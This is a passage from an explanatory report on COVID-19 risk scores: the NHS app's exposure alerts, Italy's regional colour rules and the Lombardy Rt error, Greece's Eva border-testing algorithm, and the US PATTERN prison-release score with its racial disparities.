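| Three rows apart on a bus | 25 | 3 m | 1 | 2.8 | No |
| Neighbours on either side of a thin wall | 30 | 2.5 m | 1 | 4.8 | Yes |

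In the last row, the phones are only a metre apart. The wall weakens the signal, making them seem further apart, but the estimated distance is still short enough for an alert. The neighbour has run almost no risk, while the passenger on a stuffy bus may have run a real one. A phone in a back pocket could cause the opposite mistake, a missed alert, because the body also blocks the signal.

This measurement was nonetheless much finer than the searches of location records in Chengdu and Israel, and the score accounted for infectiousness, which those searches did not.

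### Advice from the app, orders from tracers

From 28 September 2020, people in England had a legal duty to isolate if a tracer from NHS Test and Trace, the national tracing service, told them they had been in close contact with a case. Fines started at £1,000 and could reach £10,000 for repeated offences. The regulations expressly excluded notifications from the app. Wales made the same distinction.

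The main reason was the app's anonymity. Officials had no record of who had received an alert, so they could not have enforced a duty to obey it. Making the alerts binding would have meant collecting names, which would probably have driven away many users. A person could therefore be fined heavily for ignoring a phone call but not for ignoring an alert about the same meeting.

Anonymity also meant that nobody could correct a mistaken alert. The NHS app did not tell users who the infected person was or where they had met, and no helpline could look it up. Its alerts were therefore harder to contest than those in Israel, which had a hotline. This mattered much less, because users who were sure an alert was wrong could disregard it, whereas Israelis had to stay at home until the ministry answered.

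The lack of a legal duty disadvantaged some people with low incomes. England paid £500 to low-paid workers who had to isolate and could not work from home, but those who had only an alert from the app could not claim it at first because they could not prove they had received one. In December 2020 the government added a way to apply through the app. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Answers in the App Store* (2023) counts financial help for people isolating among the measures meant to limit inequality, but notes that people without adequate digital access or skills could not use tracing apps at all. It calls for strong regulation and oversight of these technologies, and for a means of redress.

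### The alerts of July 2021

In July 2021 infections were rising quickly and people were meeting more often, as England prepared to lift most of its remaining restrictions on 19 July. The app sent about 619,000 alerts in England and Wales in the week to 14 July and a record 689,000 or so in the week to 21 July. Newspapers called the surge in alerts the "pingdemic". Shops closed early, factories cut shifts, and some users deleted the app or switched off its tracing function.

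The scoring worked as its designers intended, producing more alerts as infected users and meetings increased. But the threshold had been set when few people were vaccinated, and everyone who passed it got the same advice, whether they had spent 20 minutes or a whole day with the infected person.

On 20 July, a business minister, Paul Scully, said publicly that it was up to individuals and employers whether people isolated after an app alert. The prime minister's office replied that people should isolate if they received one.

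The government then created exemptions. It let up to 10,000 workers at supermarket depots and food factories take daily tests instead of isolating. In 16 sectors, including energy, water and transport, employers could ask the responsible government department to exempt named workers who were fully vaccinated. The alerts were only advice, so formally nobody needed an exemption from them. Employers wanted exemptions anyway, which suggests that many workplaces treated the alerts as orders. The exemptions depended on a worker's importance to the economy, so a shop assistant or hairdresser with the same exposure and a negative test still had to choose between losing pay and ignoring the advice.

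On 2 August the government narrowed the rule for people who tested positive without symptoms. The app had looked for their contacts over the five days before the test, and it now looked back only two. If two colleagues had lunch together on Monday and one of them tested positive on Friday, the other would have received an alert only under the old rule. By 2 August infections were falling, and alerts had already dropped to just under 400,000 in the week to 28 July, so the change does not explain the end of the surge.

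Testing was the more lasting remedy. From 16 August, fully vaccinated contacts in England no longer had to isolate, and the government advised them to take a test instead. Wales had made a similar change on 7 August. Most adults who received an app alert were now advised only to take a test, and a government with enough tests could have offered unvaccinated contacts the same alternative to isolation.

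### How many infections the app prevented

The best-known estimate of the NHS app's effect is that it prevented around 1 million cases, 44,000 hospitalisations and 9,600 deaths in its first year. It comes from Michelle Kendall, Christophe Fraser and colleagues at Oxford, where researchers had also advised on the app's design. Jiang and Zheng (2023) repeat it in *Personal Information Protection and Privacy Policy Compliance of Health Code Apps*, a study of China's health codes.

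An earlier Oxford analysis, led by Chris Wymant and Luca Ferretti, covered the period from launch to the end of 2020, when about 16.5 million people, 28% of the population, regularly used the app. The researchers estimated the number of cases prevented in two ways. The first began with the app's alerts. It had sent about 1.7 million, and about 6% of the people alerted later developed symptoms and tested positive. The researchers estimated how many people each of them would have infected, how many of those infections their isolation prevented, and how many further cases would have followed. Multiplying these figures together gave 284,000 cases prevented. The second method, which compared otherwise similar neighbouring areas with different numbers of app users, gave 594,000.

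The first method relies on assumptions about how well people followed the advice, which the app could not measure. The second relies on matching areas, but people may also be more careful in places where many install a tracing app. Both methods found a large effect, though one estimate is twice the other. About a million cases is a reasonable central figure for the first year, but it comes from the multiplication method, and varying that method's assumptions gives anything from 450,000 to 1.4 million.

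The 6% is close to a positive predictive value, though it leaves out infected people who had no symptoms or took no test. It means one confirmed infection for every 17 alerts, compared with one for every 28 people flagged in Israel by the Comptroller's count and one for every 16,700 in Chengdu. The researchers found that the figure was similar to the one for contacts reached by manual tracers in Britain, whereas in Israel interviews had done several times better than phone tracking.

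Results elsewhere were often worse. Lokshina and Lanting's *COVID-19 digital proximity-tracing applications* (2026) examined apps in several countries and concluded that they had a limited effect on transmission because few people used them and health services did not integrate them well. In 2021, before the first-year estimate for the NHS app existed, Appelman and colleagues found that the debate rested on contradictory and incomparable methods, and that the evidence did not show tracing apps to be central or even necessary to an effective response.

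These findings are compatible because an app's effect depends on six steps. The infected person must use the app, take a test and share the result. The contact must also use the app, their phone must register the meeting, and they must then stay at home. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, all six succeed only 26% of the time ($0.8^6 = 0.26$), and at 50% each, less than 2% of the time. Britain's app was linked to a large free testing service, which other countries did not always have.

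### Testing the score on 7 million contacts

The strongest evidence about the risk score came from a later study by Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues of 7 million contacts whom the app had alerted between April 2021 and February 2022. About 240,000 of them (3.4%) went on to report a positive test. Contacts with higher scores were more likely to test positive, so the formula did measure risk. A long meeting at a greater distance carried about the same risk as a short one close up.

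The duration of exposure mattered most. The chance of a reported infection initially rose by about 1.1 percentage points per hour of exposure, and kept rising over several days. Half of the alerts were for exposures shorter than about 42 minutes, but half of the transmissions came from exposures longer than about six hours. Members of the same household made up roughly 6% of contacts and 40% of transmissions.

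A single threshold therefore gave the same advice to people with very different risks. Someone who had spent 42 minutes near a patient had a risk of around 1%, while someone who had spent a weekend with one had a risk many times higher. The app held enough information to treat them differently, for example by suggesting a test to the first and isolation to the second. Raising the threshold would have spared many people from advice to isolate while missing relatively few infections, and the government could have calculated this trade-off in July 2021 if it had done this analysis by then.

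The study counts only contacts who passed the threshold, so it cannot show how many infections the app missed among those below it. It also counts infections only if people took a test and reported it, and those with a long exposure to a sick relative may have been more likely to do so than those who got an unexplained alert.

The app closed on 27 April 2023. England had ended the legal duty to isolate in February 2022 and most free testing that April, which left the app with few positive results to act on. Phones deleted received codes after 14 days and the contacts had never reached a central database, so there was no national record of meetings to dispose of, whereas China had one.

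### The Oxford white paper and the Covid-19 Inquiry

The white paper *Digital pandemic preparedness* (2026), by Kendall, Abeler-Dörner, Fraser and colleagues, was one of two assessments published in Britain on 19 November 2026. It reviews Bluetooth tracing and sets out what such tools would need to work against a range of diseases. Oxford Martin School's *Researchers urge significant 'peacetime' investment in contact tracing apps* gives its main recommendations. At least 90 countries used tracing apps, with an estimated 600 million users, but many launched them only after the first wave and shortly before vaccines. The researchers want governments to fund the apps and settle questions of trust, privacy and fairness between pandemics, so that the apps are ready in the first days of the next one.

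They also stress that digital tracing depends on testing. An app can easily handle a sudden rise in cases, but laboratories can process only a limited number of tests a day. They suggest that alerts based on symptoms and rapid home tests could help to fill the gap. Alerts based on symptoms would arrive sooner, but colds would trigger many of them. Isolating people because of these alerts would bring back part of the problem with Moscow's decree, whereas a mistaken alert that led to a home test would do little harm.

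Several people who wrote the white paper built or evaluated the tools it recommends funding, and they acknowledge that the apps had no measurable effect in some countries. Their case for early preparation is strong for Britain, which lost several months to a failed first design. It is weaker for the next disease, because Bluetooth distance is a poor guide to exposure if the infection spreads through water, or through air across a whole building.

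The other assessment was the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026), which covers all four nations of the United Kingdom from January 2020 to June 2022. Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry* summarises the findings. Britain had a reliable test in January 2020 but too little coordinated laboratory capacity, and it halted widespread community testing by March. People told to isolate received too little financial and practical support, which made it harder to comply. People already excluded from digital services found the apps difficult to use. The Inquiry made nine recommendations, including a single system for the whole country with reliable financial support. This support would do more for a low-paid contact than a more accurate score, since she would lose wages by isolating even if the alert was right.

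The Inquiry also criticised how data were collected and how measures were evaluated. ADPH (2026), the association of Britain's directors of public health, agreed that poor access to real-time data made it very hard to see what was working locally. It wants the health service and councils to routinely share detailed figures, down to postcode level, with local teams. Exposure notification could not have supplied these figures, because its designers deliberately kept contacts' identities and whereabouts from the government. A future system could collect more, but directors of public health would then hold some records that the NHS app's users were promised nobody would have.

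## Scoring places: Italy's regional colours and Greece's border testing

The NHS app scored single meetings between two phones, whereas Italy and Greece scored groups of people. From November 2020 each Italian region had a colour that determined whether its residents could leave their town or open their shops. In the summer of 2020 Greece ranked arriving travellers by where they came from to choose whom to test. Italy assigned its colours by fixed rules, while Greece's system, Eva, learned from its own test results and can fairly be called AI.

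### Twenty-one indicators and a colour

A decree of April 2020 set 21 indicators for monitoring the epidemic in each of Italy's regions and autonomous provinces. *The Traffic Light Approach* (Paroni, D'Apice and colleagues, 2021) lists them with their thresholds. Six measured the quality of a region's data, such as the share of symptomatic cases with a known date of first symptoms. Six concerned testing and contact tracing, such as the median time from first symptoms to diagnosis, which was to be at most five days. The other nine covered the spread of the virus and the state of the hospitals, where COVID patients were to fill no more than 30% of intensive care beds.

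One of these nine was the reproduction number, Rt, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when Rt is above 1 and shrinks when it is below.

Each week the indicators produced a colour in four steps:

1. A region that failed the data-quality checks automatically counted as high-risk.
2. For the others, one set of questions gave the probability that the virus was spreading and another gave the likely impact on health services. A matrix combined the two into a risk class from very low to very high.
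3. Rt placed the region in one of four scenarios, with scenario 4 the worst.
4. Under the November rules, a region with high or very high risk was red in scenario 4 and orange in scenario 3. A region in scenario 1 or 2 was yellow whatever its risk class.

Rt therefore mattered far more than the other 20 indicators. In the legal analysis *I danni da illegittima misura di contenimento della pandemia*, Natoli (2021) notes that a region with an Rt below 1.25 was automatically yellow. In January 2021 the government tightened the rules so that an Rt of 1.25, instead of 1.5, could make a region red, and high risk could make it orange even in scenario 1.

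*Impact of tiered measures on social contact and mixing patterns*, a survey study, lists what each colour allowed. *Impact of tiered measures on social contact and mixing patterns* includes these rules, which had exceptions for work, health and other proven needs:

| | Yellow | Orange | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going out between 10 pm and 5 am | No | No | No |
| Travel to other towns | Yes | No | No |
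| Moving around one's own town | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eating in bars and restaurants before 6 pm | Yes | No | No |
| Middle school in person | Yes | Yes | No |

Red also closed most retail shops.

The health minister signed an order for each change, after hearing the region's president and a national monitoring body. A person therefore made the final decision, but the order normally followed the score. Restrictions eased more slowly than they tightened, because a region had to show better figures for 14 days before its colour improved.

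Few people could have worked out their region's colour. Paroni and colleagues found that the rules were scattered over several documents, that some thresholds were unclear, and that nothing stated which indicators were used to answer which questions. Natoli compares the monitoring body to a police officer working a traffic light, and doubts whether even that body knew the rules. In December 2020 Abruzzo, then red, ignored the rules and declared itself orange about a week before the government agreed.

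### A blank field in Lombardy

In mid-January 2021 the monitoring body's weekly report gave Lombardy, which has about 10 million people, an Rt of 1.4 and put it in the red zone. Regione Lombardia (2021) objected to the draft order on 15 January, pointing out in its technical reply that weekly new cases had fallen slightly, from 13,721 to 13,469, and that the Rt figure described the situation on 30 December. The minister signed the order the next day. Ministero della Salute's *Misure urgenti di contenimento e gestione dell'emergenza sanitaria nella Regione Lombardia* (2021) imposed the red-zone rules from 17 to 31 January, so the Rt figure was already 18 days old when they took effect.

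The figure was also wrong. The national health institute, the Istituto Superiore di Sanità (ISS), estimated Rt from the number of people whose symptoms began on each day. For each positive case, the region reported a "clinical status", from mild to severe, and if possible the date of first symptoms. The ISS press release *Lombardia, l'algoritmo è corretto e funziona in modo uguale* (2021) explains that the program at first counted a case with a date but no status as symptomatic, since a date implied symptoms. If the status was still blank when the patient recovered or died, the program reclassified the case as asymptomatic and removed it from the count.

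Lombardy had sent many more of these incomplete records than other regions, and had recently marked many of the patients as recovered. As a result, the program removed cases from the earlier weeks but not from the latest one. Suppose 5,000 people with symptoms fell ill every week, and the region also sent 5,000 incomplete records a week for people without symptoms. The program would count 10,000 symptomatic cases in the latest week but only 5,000 in the week before, after removing the incomplete records. The epidemic would seem to have doubled even though the number of people falling ill each week had stayed the same.

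On 20 January Lombardy sent corrected records. According to Blitz Quotidiano, the corrections reduced the number of people with first symptoms in the second half of December, the period used for the estimate, from 14,180 to 4,918, and the average Rt from 1.4 to 0.88. Because of one field in the database, a shrinking epidemic had appeared to be growing fast.

On 23 January, after seven days in red, the minister moved Lombardy to orange from the next day. Its 10 million people had spent a total of 70 million person-days under red restrictions. They would have faced some restrictions that week even without the error, because the correct colour was orange. *Il documento dell'ISS che attribuisce alla Regione l'errore sulla zona rossa* (Bassani, 2021) quotes the monitoring body's document, according to which the corrected data put Lombardy in scenario 1 but still at high risk. But the difference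 between red and orange was large for anyone with a shop or a child in middle school.

### The dispute over blame

The ISS and Lombardy blamed each other. The ISS said that its algorithm had not changed since April 2020 and was the same for every region. It sent the regions their estimates each week to check, and took no reply as approval. It also said that Lombardy had never objected before, although the ISS had repeatedly warned it about the blank fields.

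The region denied any mistake. Letizia Moratti, who had become its vice-president and head of health about ten days earlier, insisted that its data were correct. LegnanoNews' *Covid, vicepresidente Moratti* (2021) quotes her complaint that the minister had wanted the region to say the error was its own. Marco Trivelli, the head of the region's welfare department, told VareseNews (2021) that the region did not know how the ISS calculated Rt.

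The evidence on the immediate cause favours the ISS. In an email of 22 January, Trivelli himself asked for a recalculation because the region had revised the clinical status field. The ISS had also explained its method to all the regions in a teleconference on 8 June 2020, according to its note on the calculation. VareseNews (2021) reports that mayors in Lombardy asked why only their region had trouble with an algorithm that had been used for every region for 36 weeks.

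But the design made such an error likely. The ISS described its treatment of incomplete records as a conservative way to avoid overcounting symptomatic cases, but it overcounted them in the most recent weeks, which determined the colour. The ISS knew that Lombardy's records were unusually incomplete, yet none of the six data-quality indicators measured whether a region had filled in the clinical status. Since a region's silence counted as consent, it could also approve a wrong estimate without anyone looking at it.

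The region's objection on 15 January was a good reason to recheck the figures, because a stable number of cases is hard to reconcile with an Rt of 1.4. Moratti asked the minister to suspend the order for 48 hours to compare figures, and he refused. Two days might not have been enough, since the region took until 20 January to correct its records, but a pause would have given both sides a reason to hurry.

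### Who could challenge a colour

No resident of Lombardy could appeal individually, because the colour did not depend on any one person's health or movements. Even a patient whose record had the blank field could not have known that this had contributed to closing her town.

The region itself could sue, and did so on 19 January in the administrative court of Lazio, which hears challenges to the national government's decisions. Brigo (2021), in *Ricorso lombardo contro la zona rossa, udienza al tar fissata per giovedì*, reports that the region challenged the scenarios and risk levels used as criteria for the colours. The judge heard the case on 21 January and adjourned it to the following week to obtain epidemiological data, according to VareseNews' *Zona Rossa, rinviata a lunedì la decisione del Tar sul ricorso lombardo* (2021). By then the minister had changed the colour, so the urgent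 hearing lapsed. The region's president, Attilio Fontana, told LegnanoNews (2021) that the case itself would continue.

Residents therefore depended on a region that was contesting the government's thresholds when the error was in its own files. Their mayors had no such conflict of interest, but they lacked the data and could only ask the region to publish it.

Individuals and businesses could also go to the administrative court, though mainly to claim damages afterwards. Natoli explains that they normally had 60 days to seek the annulment of an order and 120 days to claim damages. Since the minister had already annulled this order, a shopkeeper could claim damages without challenging it first. The claim would be against the ministry, because its order had closed the shop, and the ministry could then argue with the region over who should pay. Lombardy's traders' association estimated the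 cost of the week, which fell during the winter sales, at €600 million.

SaronnoNews' *Lombardia in zona rossa, il Codacons attiva una azione collettiva* (2021) reports that Codacons, a consumer group, planned a joint claim of €20,000 for each shop because a class action was not available. Codacons intended to file once the court had ruled on the region's case, so a shopkeeper who joined would have had to wait for two lawsuits to recover one week's income.

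Other cases that year show how little the courts could do about short restrictions. In Piedmont, then a yellow region, the president closed larger shops for a single day, 1 May 2021. *Nota a T.A.R. Piemonte, decreto presidenziale 30 aprile 2021, n. 163* records that the court set the full hearing for 9 February 2022, nine months after the closure.

An urgent ruling could come much faster, but a change in the region's colour could then keep it from taking effect. On 11 January 2021 a group of private applicants challenged a Lombardy order that kept pupils on distance learning, and TAR Lombardia ruled within days in its *Decreto presidenziale 32/2021* (2021). The region then became a red zone, and Blitz Quotidiano's *Lombardia zona rossa, Fontana* quotes Fontana saying that the schools would not reopen despite the ruling.

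### Greece's shortage of tests

Greece reopened to tourists on 1 July 2020 because its economy could not bear a longer closure, as Hamsa Bastani, one of Eva's designers, told WBUR's *How Greece used AI to reopen its borders and curb COVID* (2022). Other countries quarantined or tested all arrivals, or sorted whole nations by their published case or death rates. Greece had far too few tests for everyone. In the peak season, travellers submitted about 42,000 arrival forms a day, one per household, and Eva allocated about 5,300 tests.

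*Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues (*Nature*, September 2021), explains how the Eva system distributed Greece's border tests. Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program improves its choices by observing their results. Eva ran at all 40 points of entry from 6 August to 1 November 2020.

Selected travellers gave a sample on arrival and had to isolate for the 24 to 48 hours that the laboratory needed. Those who tested positive went into quarantine and tracers looked for their contacts, while the rest continued their trips. About 2 in 1,000 travellers tested positive, so each infection found required roughly 500 people to isolate for a day or two, or between 500 and 1,000 person-days. The equivalent figure was 395 in Israel, by the Comptroller's count, and 50,000 in Chengdu. Quarantining every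 arrival for 14 days would have required about 7,000 person-days for each infected traveller, but it would also have isolated those Eva missed.

### How Eva chose whom to test

Eva first sorted travellers into types, starting with one type per country. Once a week it ran a LASSO regression on the last two weeks of results to find regions, age groups or sexes with more infections than their country's average. This statistical method discards factors that add little to a prediction. Any risky region it found became its own type.

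Next, Eva estimated the prevalence of infection in each type every day, from test results no more than 16 days old. Simply dividing positives by tests would have been unreliable, because one infected traveller among 50 from a small country gives 2%, which may be pure luck. Eva therefore combined each type's results with the general pattern among countries under the same entry rules:

$$\text{estimated prevalence} = \frac{a + \text{positives}}{a + b + \text{tests}}$$

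The numbers $a$ and $b$ describe that general pattern. Suppose $a = 0.4$ and $b = 199.6$, for a typical prevalence of 0.2%. One positive in 50 tests then gives an estimate of 0.56%, and 20 positives in 1,000 tests give 1.7%. The raw rate is 2% in both cases, but Eva would give it much more weight in the second.

The last step was to allocate the tests. Sending them all to the types with the highest estimates would have found the most infected people that day, but it would soon have left Eva with no recent results for any other type, and Eva would have missed an outbreak in a country that used to be safe. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler facing many machines must decide how often to play the one that has paid best so far and how often to try others that might pay better.

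Eva solved it by giving each type a score, called an optimistic Gittins index. In a simplified form,

$$\text{score} = \hat{p} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max(p - \text{score},\, 0)\big].$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the estimated prevalence and $p$ is the unknown true prevalence. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the values $p$ might have, given the results so far, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight the program gives to information for later use. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large when the true prevalence could plausibly be much higher than the estimate and shrinks to zero as results accumulate.

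For example, suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9 and that thousands of tests have shown country A's prevalence to be 0.5%. Country B has had few tests. There is a three in four chance that its prevalence is 0.2% and a one in four chance that it is 1%, so its estimated prevalence is 0.4%. A has a score of 0.5% and B a score of 0.82%, so the next test goes to a traveller from B. If further tests show that B's prevalence is really 0.2%, its score falls to 0.2% and the tests go to travellers from A.

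Laboratories took up to two days to return results. With no new results during the day, the type with the highest score would have received thousands of tests in a row. After allocating each test, Eva therefore reduced the estimated uncertainty about that type as if an average result had already come back, which lowered the type's score and let other types be tested. Each airport and port had its own supply of tests, so Eva also gave priority to types arriving where the most tests remained.

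After an early spike, about 40% of the tests went to travellers whom a program aimed only at finding immediate positives would not have tested. As a result, average prevalence among those tested was about 20% lower than it could have been. Officials could easily have seen these tests as a waste, so the designers chose methods they could show on a dashboard as ranges of uncertainty around each estimate. Eva's software cost $17 to $25 a day to run.

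### How many infected travellers Eva found

Bastani and colleagues compared Eva with four simpler ways of using the same number of tests. One tested travellers at random, which had been Greece's first plan. The others tested travellers in proportion to a published statistic for their country of origin. For every 100 infected travellers that Eva found, they estimate that the alternatives would have found:

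| | Peak season (6 August to 1 October) | October |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive tests in the country | 80 | 87 |
| Deaths per head | 73 | 89 |
| Cases per head | 69 | 92 |
| Random testing | 54 | 73 |

Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing at the peak, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as the methods based on published figures. The advantage shrank in October because fewer people were travelling, so the tests covered a larger share of them and it mattered less how Eva ranked them.

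Eva still missed most infected travellers. At the peak Greece tested about 18% of arrivals, so random testing would have found roughly 18% of the infected ones and Eva about a third.

These are estimates, because Greece never ran the alternatives. The researchers reweighted Eva's results. If Eva tested 60% of the arrivals from a country and random testing would have reached 20%, they assumed that random testing would have found a third as many infections there. The method is sound because Eva picked people at random within each type. But nobody had counted how many of the people who filed a form actually arrived, so the researchers had to estimate that too.

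Some of the researchers' choices favoured the alternatives to Eva. They let the alternatives use statistics that had been cleaned up afterwards, whereas in real time about half of the daily testing figures were missing and Spain once reported a large negative number of deaths. They also assumed that each alternative would have had the same entry rules that Eva had helped to set.

Eva's developers evaluated the system themselves and, for privacy, published only ratios, not the number of infections found. They did not measure whether Eva reduced the spread of the virus inside Greece. In an outside commentary in Nature, Obermeyer (2021) welcomed the system as one of few successes in applying machine learning to the pandemic.

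### From estimates to entry rules

Eva's estimates also affected people it never selected for testing. Greece barred foreigners from countries on the European Union's black list, who accounted for under 3% of arrivals. It put ten other countries on its own grey list, so everyone coming from them needed a negative laboratory test before travelling. Eva identified candidates for the grey list, and discussions typically started when a country's estimated prevalence passed 0.5%. The COVID task force and the prime minister's office made the decisions because they wanted room to consider other factors.

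A week after a country went on the grey list, its arrivals were about 39% lower than they would otherwise have been, and prevalence among those who still came was about 44% lower. Without the grey list, 5 of every 1,000 travellers would be infected at a prevalence of 0.5%. With it, about 610 would travel, and fewer than 2 of them would be infected. Greece would avoid more than 3 infected visitors, and about 390 people would stay away, nearly all of them healthy. Tests were scarce and expensive that summer, so the rule most affected people who could not afford one.

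Bastani and colleagues estimate that Eva let Greece act about nine days earlier than published case counts would have, and that acting earlier kept out additional infected travellers in the peak season, equal to 6.7% of the number Eva found at the border. Only the Netherlands came off the grey list before the programme ended.

The ministry responsible for civil protection also combined the estimates with travellers' itineraries to find areas of Greece that were probably receiving many infected visitors. It sent mobile testing teams there and imposed stricter distancing rules where it saw a need. Residents could therefore face new restrictions because of where visiting tourists had come from.

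### Restricting people by origin or residence

Supporters of group restrictions can point to the alternative of a national lockdown. Natoli argues that Italy's lockdown of March to May 2020 was unreasonable because it confined regions that were practically free of the virus along with the badly hit ones, and that regional colours fitted the principle of proportionality much better. Assigning colours to regions also requires no phone tracking. And people in a region share its hospitals, so there is some reason to limit even healthy people's contacts. If COVID patients fill the intensive care beds, a cyclist with a head injury cannot get one.

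Natoli argues that the sacrifice is justified only if the restrictions rest on data that are certain and that others can check, and that otherwise those harmed deserve compensation. Lombardy's restrictions did not rest on such data.

It is also unfair to restrict people by origin if origin barely predicts their risk. Bastani and colleagues tested whether published figures on cases, deaths and testing could predict which countries' travellers had a prevalence above 0.5%. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, their models scored between 0.50 and 0.52. Adding a separate adjustment for each country raised this only to 0.62. One reason is that tourists are not typical of their countries; German visitors to Greece, for instance, were younger than Germans in general. Another is that published cases lagged, by nine days for many countries.

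The researchers took Eva's own estimates as the truth, and those contain errors that no model could predict, which weakens this evidence. But other European countries were using such figures to decide who had to quarantine, and the finding suggests that many of the distinctions they drew between countries were close to arbitrary from the traveller's point of view.

Scores can also be self-confirming. If officials test mainly people from places they already suspect, they will find more infections there and feel justified in continuing. Eva's tests of uncertain types were partly a protection against this, because they regularly produced new evidence that could change a country's reputation, whether good or bad.

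A mountain village in Lombardy had the same colour as Milan because both are in the same region, however much their infections differed. Smaller areas would match people's risk more closely but give less reliable figures, so Eva split a country only when the test results supported it.

Some distinctions did not follow risk. Greece refused foreigners arriving from black-listed countries but let in its own citizens on the same flights and tested all of them. International law protects a person's right to enter their own country, so Greece had good reason to admit its citizens. But Greece considered testing safe enough for them, which weakens the health argument for excluding everyone else.

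Eva could also have created types by age or sex, so that young men from one country, for example, faced more tests than young women from the same country. It never did, because neither improved the predictions. This may only be because one person filled in the form for the whole household and gave their own age and sex. With individual forms, the program might well have found differences, and the government would have had to decide whether to act on them. The designers had left out occupation, which might have been informative, because they considered the question too invasive. Nature's editorial *Greece used AI to curb COVID* (2021) called on scientists to help lay the legal and ethical groundwork for such uses of data in health emergencies.

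How accurate a group score needs to be depends on how it is used. Greece's Eva system used the score to decide which travellers to test, and within two days a traveller's own result replaced the average for their type. In Lombardy, shops had to stay shut under the regional restrictions even if a resident tested negative every day.

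## Release from US federal prisons by risk score

Italy's colours and Greece's border tests restricted people who were otherwise free, whereas officials in US federal prisons used a risk score to help decide who could go home. In March 2020 the Federal Bureau of Prisons had about 175,000 people in custody, some of them in open dormitories where they could hardly keep apart. The score, called PATTERN, estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending.

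Home confinement is close to house arrest. The prisoner lives at an approved address under location monitoring and legally remains in the Bureau's custody. Normally the Bureau could allow it only for the last six months of a sentence, or the last 10% if that was shorter. The CARES Act, a relief law passed in late March 2020, let the Bureau exceed this limit during the emergency once the Attorney General found that it was materially affecting the prisons. William Barr made that finding on 3 April (Defender Services Office, 2020).

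In the Department of Justice's *Prioritization of Home Confinement As Appropriate in Response to COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), a two-page memorandum of 26 March, Barr had already told the Bureau to consider each prisoner's circumstances as a whole when choosing whom to release, including age, health, conduct and offence. Prisoners with "anything above a minimum score" on PATTERN would get no priority. The score was meant to be one factor among several, but the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Capstone Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons’ Response to the Coronavirus* (2023) includes an official's account that prisons in practice required people to meet every factor.

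### A tool for allotting credits

PATTERN came from the First Step Act of 2018, which ordered the Justice Department to assess every federal prisoner's risk of reoffending. Prisoners would then take courses suited to their needs, and those with lower scores could use course credits to leave prison sooner. The Department of Justice (2020) announced in January that everyone in the system had received a first assessment. Barr's memorandum gave the tool its new use about ten weeks later, thirteen days after the President declared a national emergency.

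The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to Attorney General Barr* (2020), from a coalition of more than 220 organisations, objected that PATTERN was not intended for emergency release and warned of racial disparities. PATTERN estimates the chance that someone will be arrested or return to federal custody within three years of release. But Barr needed to know how likely a person was to offend during some months at home under monitoring, and to weigh that against the danger of the virus in prison.

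The emergency rule was also stricter than the normal one. PATTERN has four risk categories: minimum, low, medium and high. Prisoners in the minimum and low categories could normally use credits towards early release, but only those in the minimum category got priority under the emergency rule.

### Fifteen items on a form

PATTERN's developers applied boosted regression, a machine-learning method, to the records of about 149,000 people released between 2009 and 2013. They used it to select and weight the items that best predicted reoffending, then converted the weights to whole points. Prison staff calculated scores by adding up the points by hand.

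The 15 items are age, criminal history, past violence, past escapes, whether the current offence was violent, whether the person is a sex offender, education, drug treatment, courses completed, work training, refusal to pay restitution, and four measures of misconduct in prison. Each sex has its own two scales, one for any reoffending and one for violent reoffending. If a prisoner's two risk categories differ, the higher one is used.

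The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) gives the corrected points for the version in use in 2020. These items mattered most:

| Item | Men, any | Men, violent | Women, any | Women, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (61 or over to 25 or under) | 0 to 35 | 0 to 20 | 0 to 25 | 0 to 5 |
| Criminal history | 0 to 40 | 0 to 20 | 0 to 40 | 0 to 10 |
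| Drug treatment, or no need for it | 0 to −9 | 0 to −3 | 0 to −12 | 0 to −3 |
| Courses completed | 0 to −8 | 0 to −4 | 0 to −4 | 0 to −4 |
| Education | 0 to −4 | 0 to −2 | 0 to −6 | 0 to −2 |
| Highest score in the minimum category | 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

For example, a 45-year-old man might have a high school diploma, no criminal history, no misconduct and an unmet need for drug treatment. On the scale for any reoffending, he gets 14 points for his age and loses 4 for the diploma, and his score of 10 puts him in the low category. His violent score is 8 − 2 = 6, just inside the minimum category, but he is classed as low risk because the worse result counts. Completing one course would take 2 points off his first score and put him in the minimum category on both scales, but the pandemic had disrupted courses across the prison system.

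The rule denied priority to every man aged 25 or under, however ill he was. A man of that age starts with 35 points and can lose at most 23 for education, courses, work training and having no drug problem, so his lowest possible score is 12. A woman of the same age could score as low as 1, well within her limit of 5.

### Unequal scores for Black and white men

The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) applied a revised version of PATTERN to 63,848 men released in 2014 and 2015, and counted how many had reoffended within three years. Its counts for the scale of any reoffending give these shares at the line Barr chose:

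| | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|
| Scored in the minimum category | 28% | 7% |
| Reoffended, among those in the minimum category | 11% | 11% |
| Scored above minimum, among those who did not reoffend | 58% | 86% |

In both groups, about one in nine of those with a minimum score reoffended, so the score meant the same thing for each. But a Black man who would not reoffend was much less likely to get a minimum score. The review cites proofs that no tool can equalise every such measure when groups reoffend at different rates, so somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters more. The reoffending figures count arrests, which depend partly on where the police look.

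The gap was much smaller among women, with 39% of white women and 35% of Black women in the minimum category. PATTERN nevertheless overestimated Black women's risk of any reoffending by 6 to 7 percentage points relative to white women with the same score. It underestimated the risk of Native American men and women by 12 to 15 points.

### Wrong points and secret cut-offs

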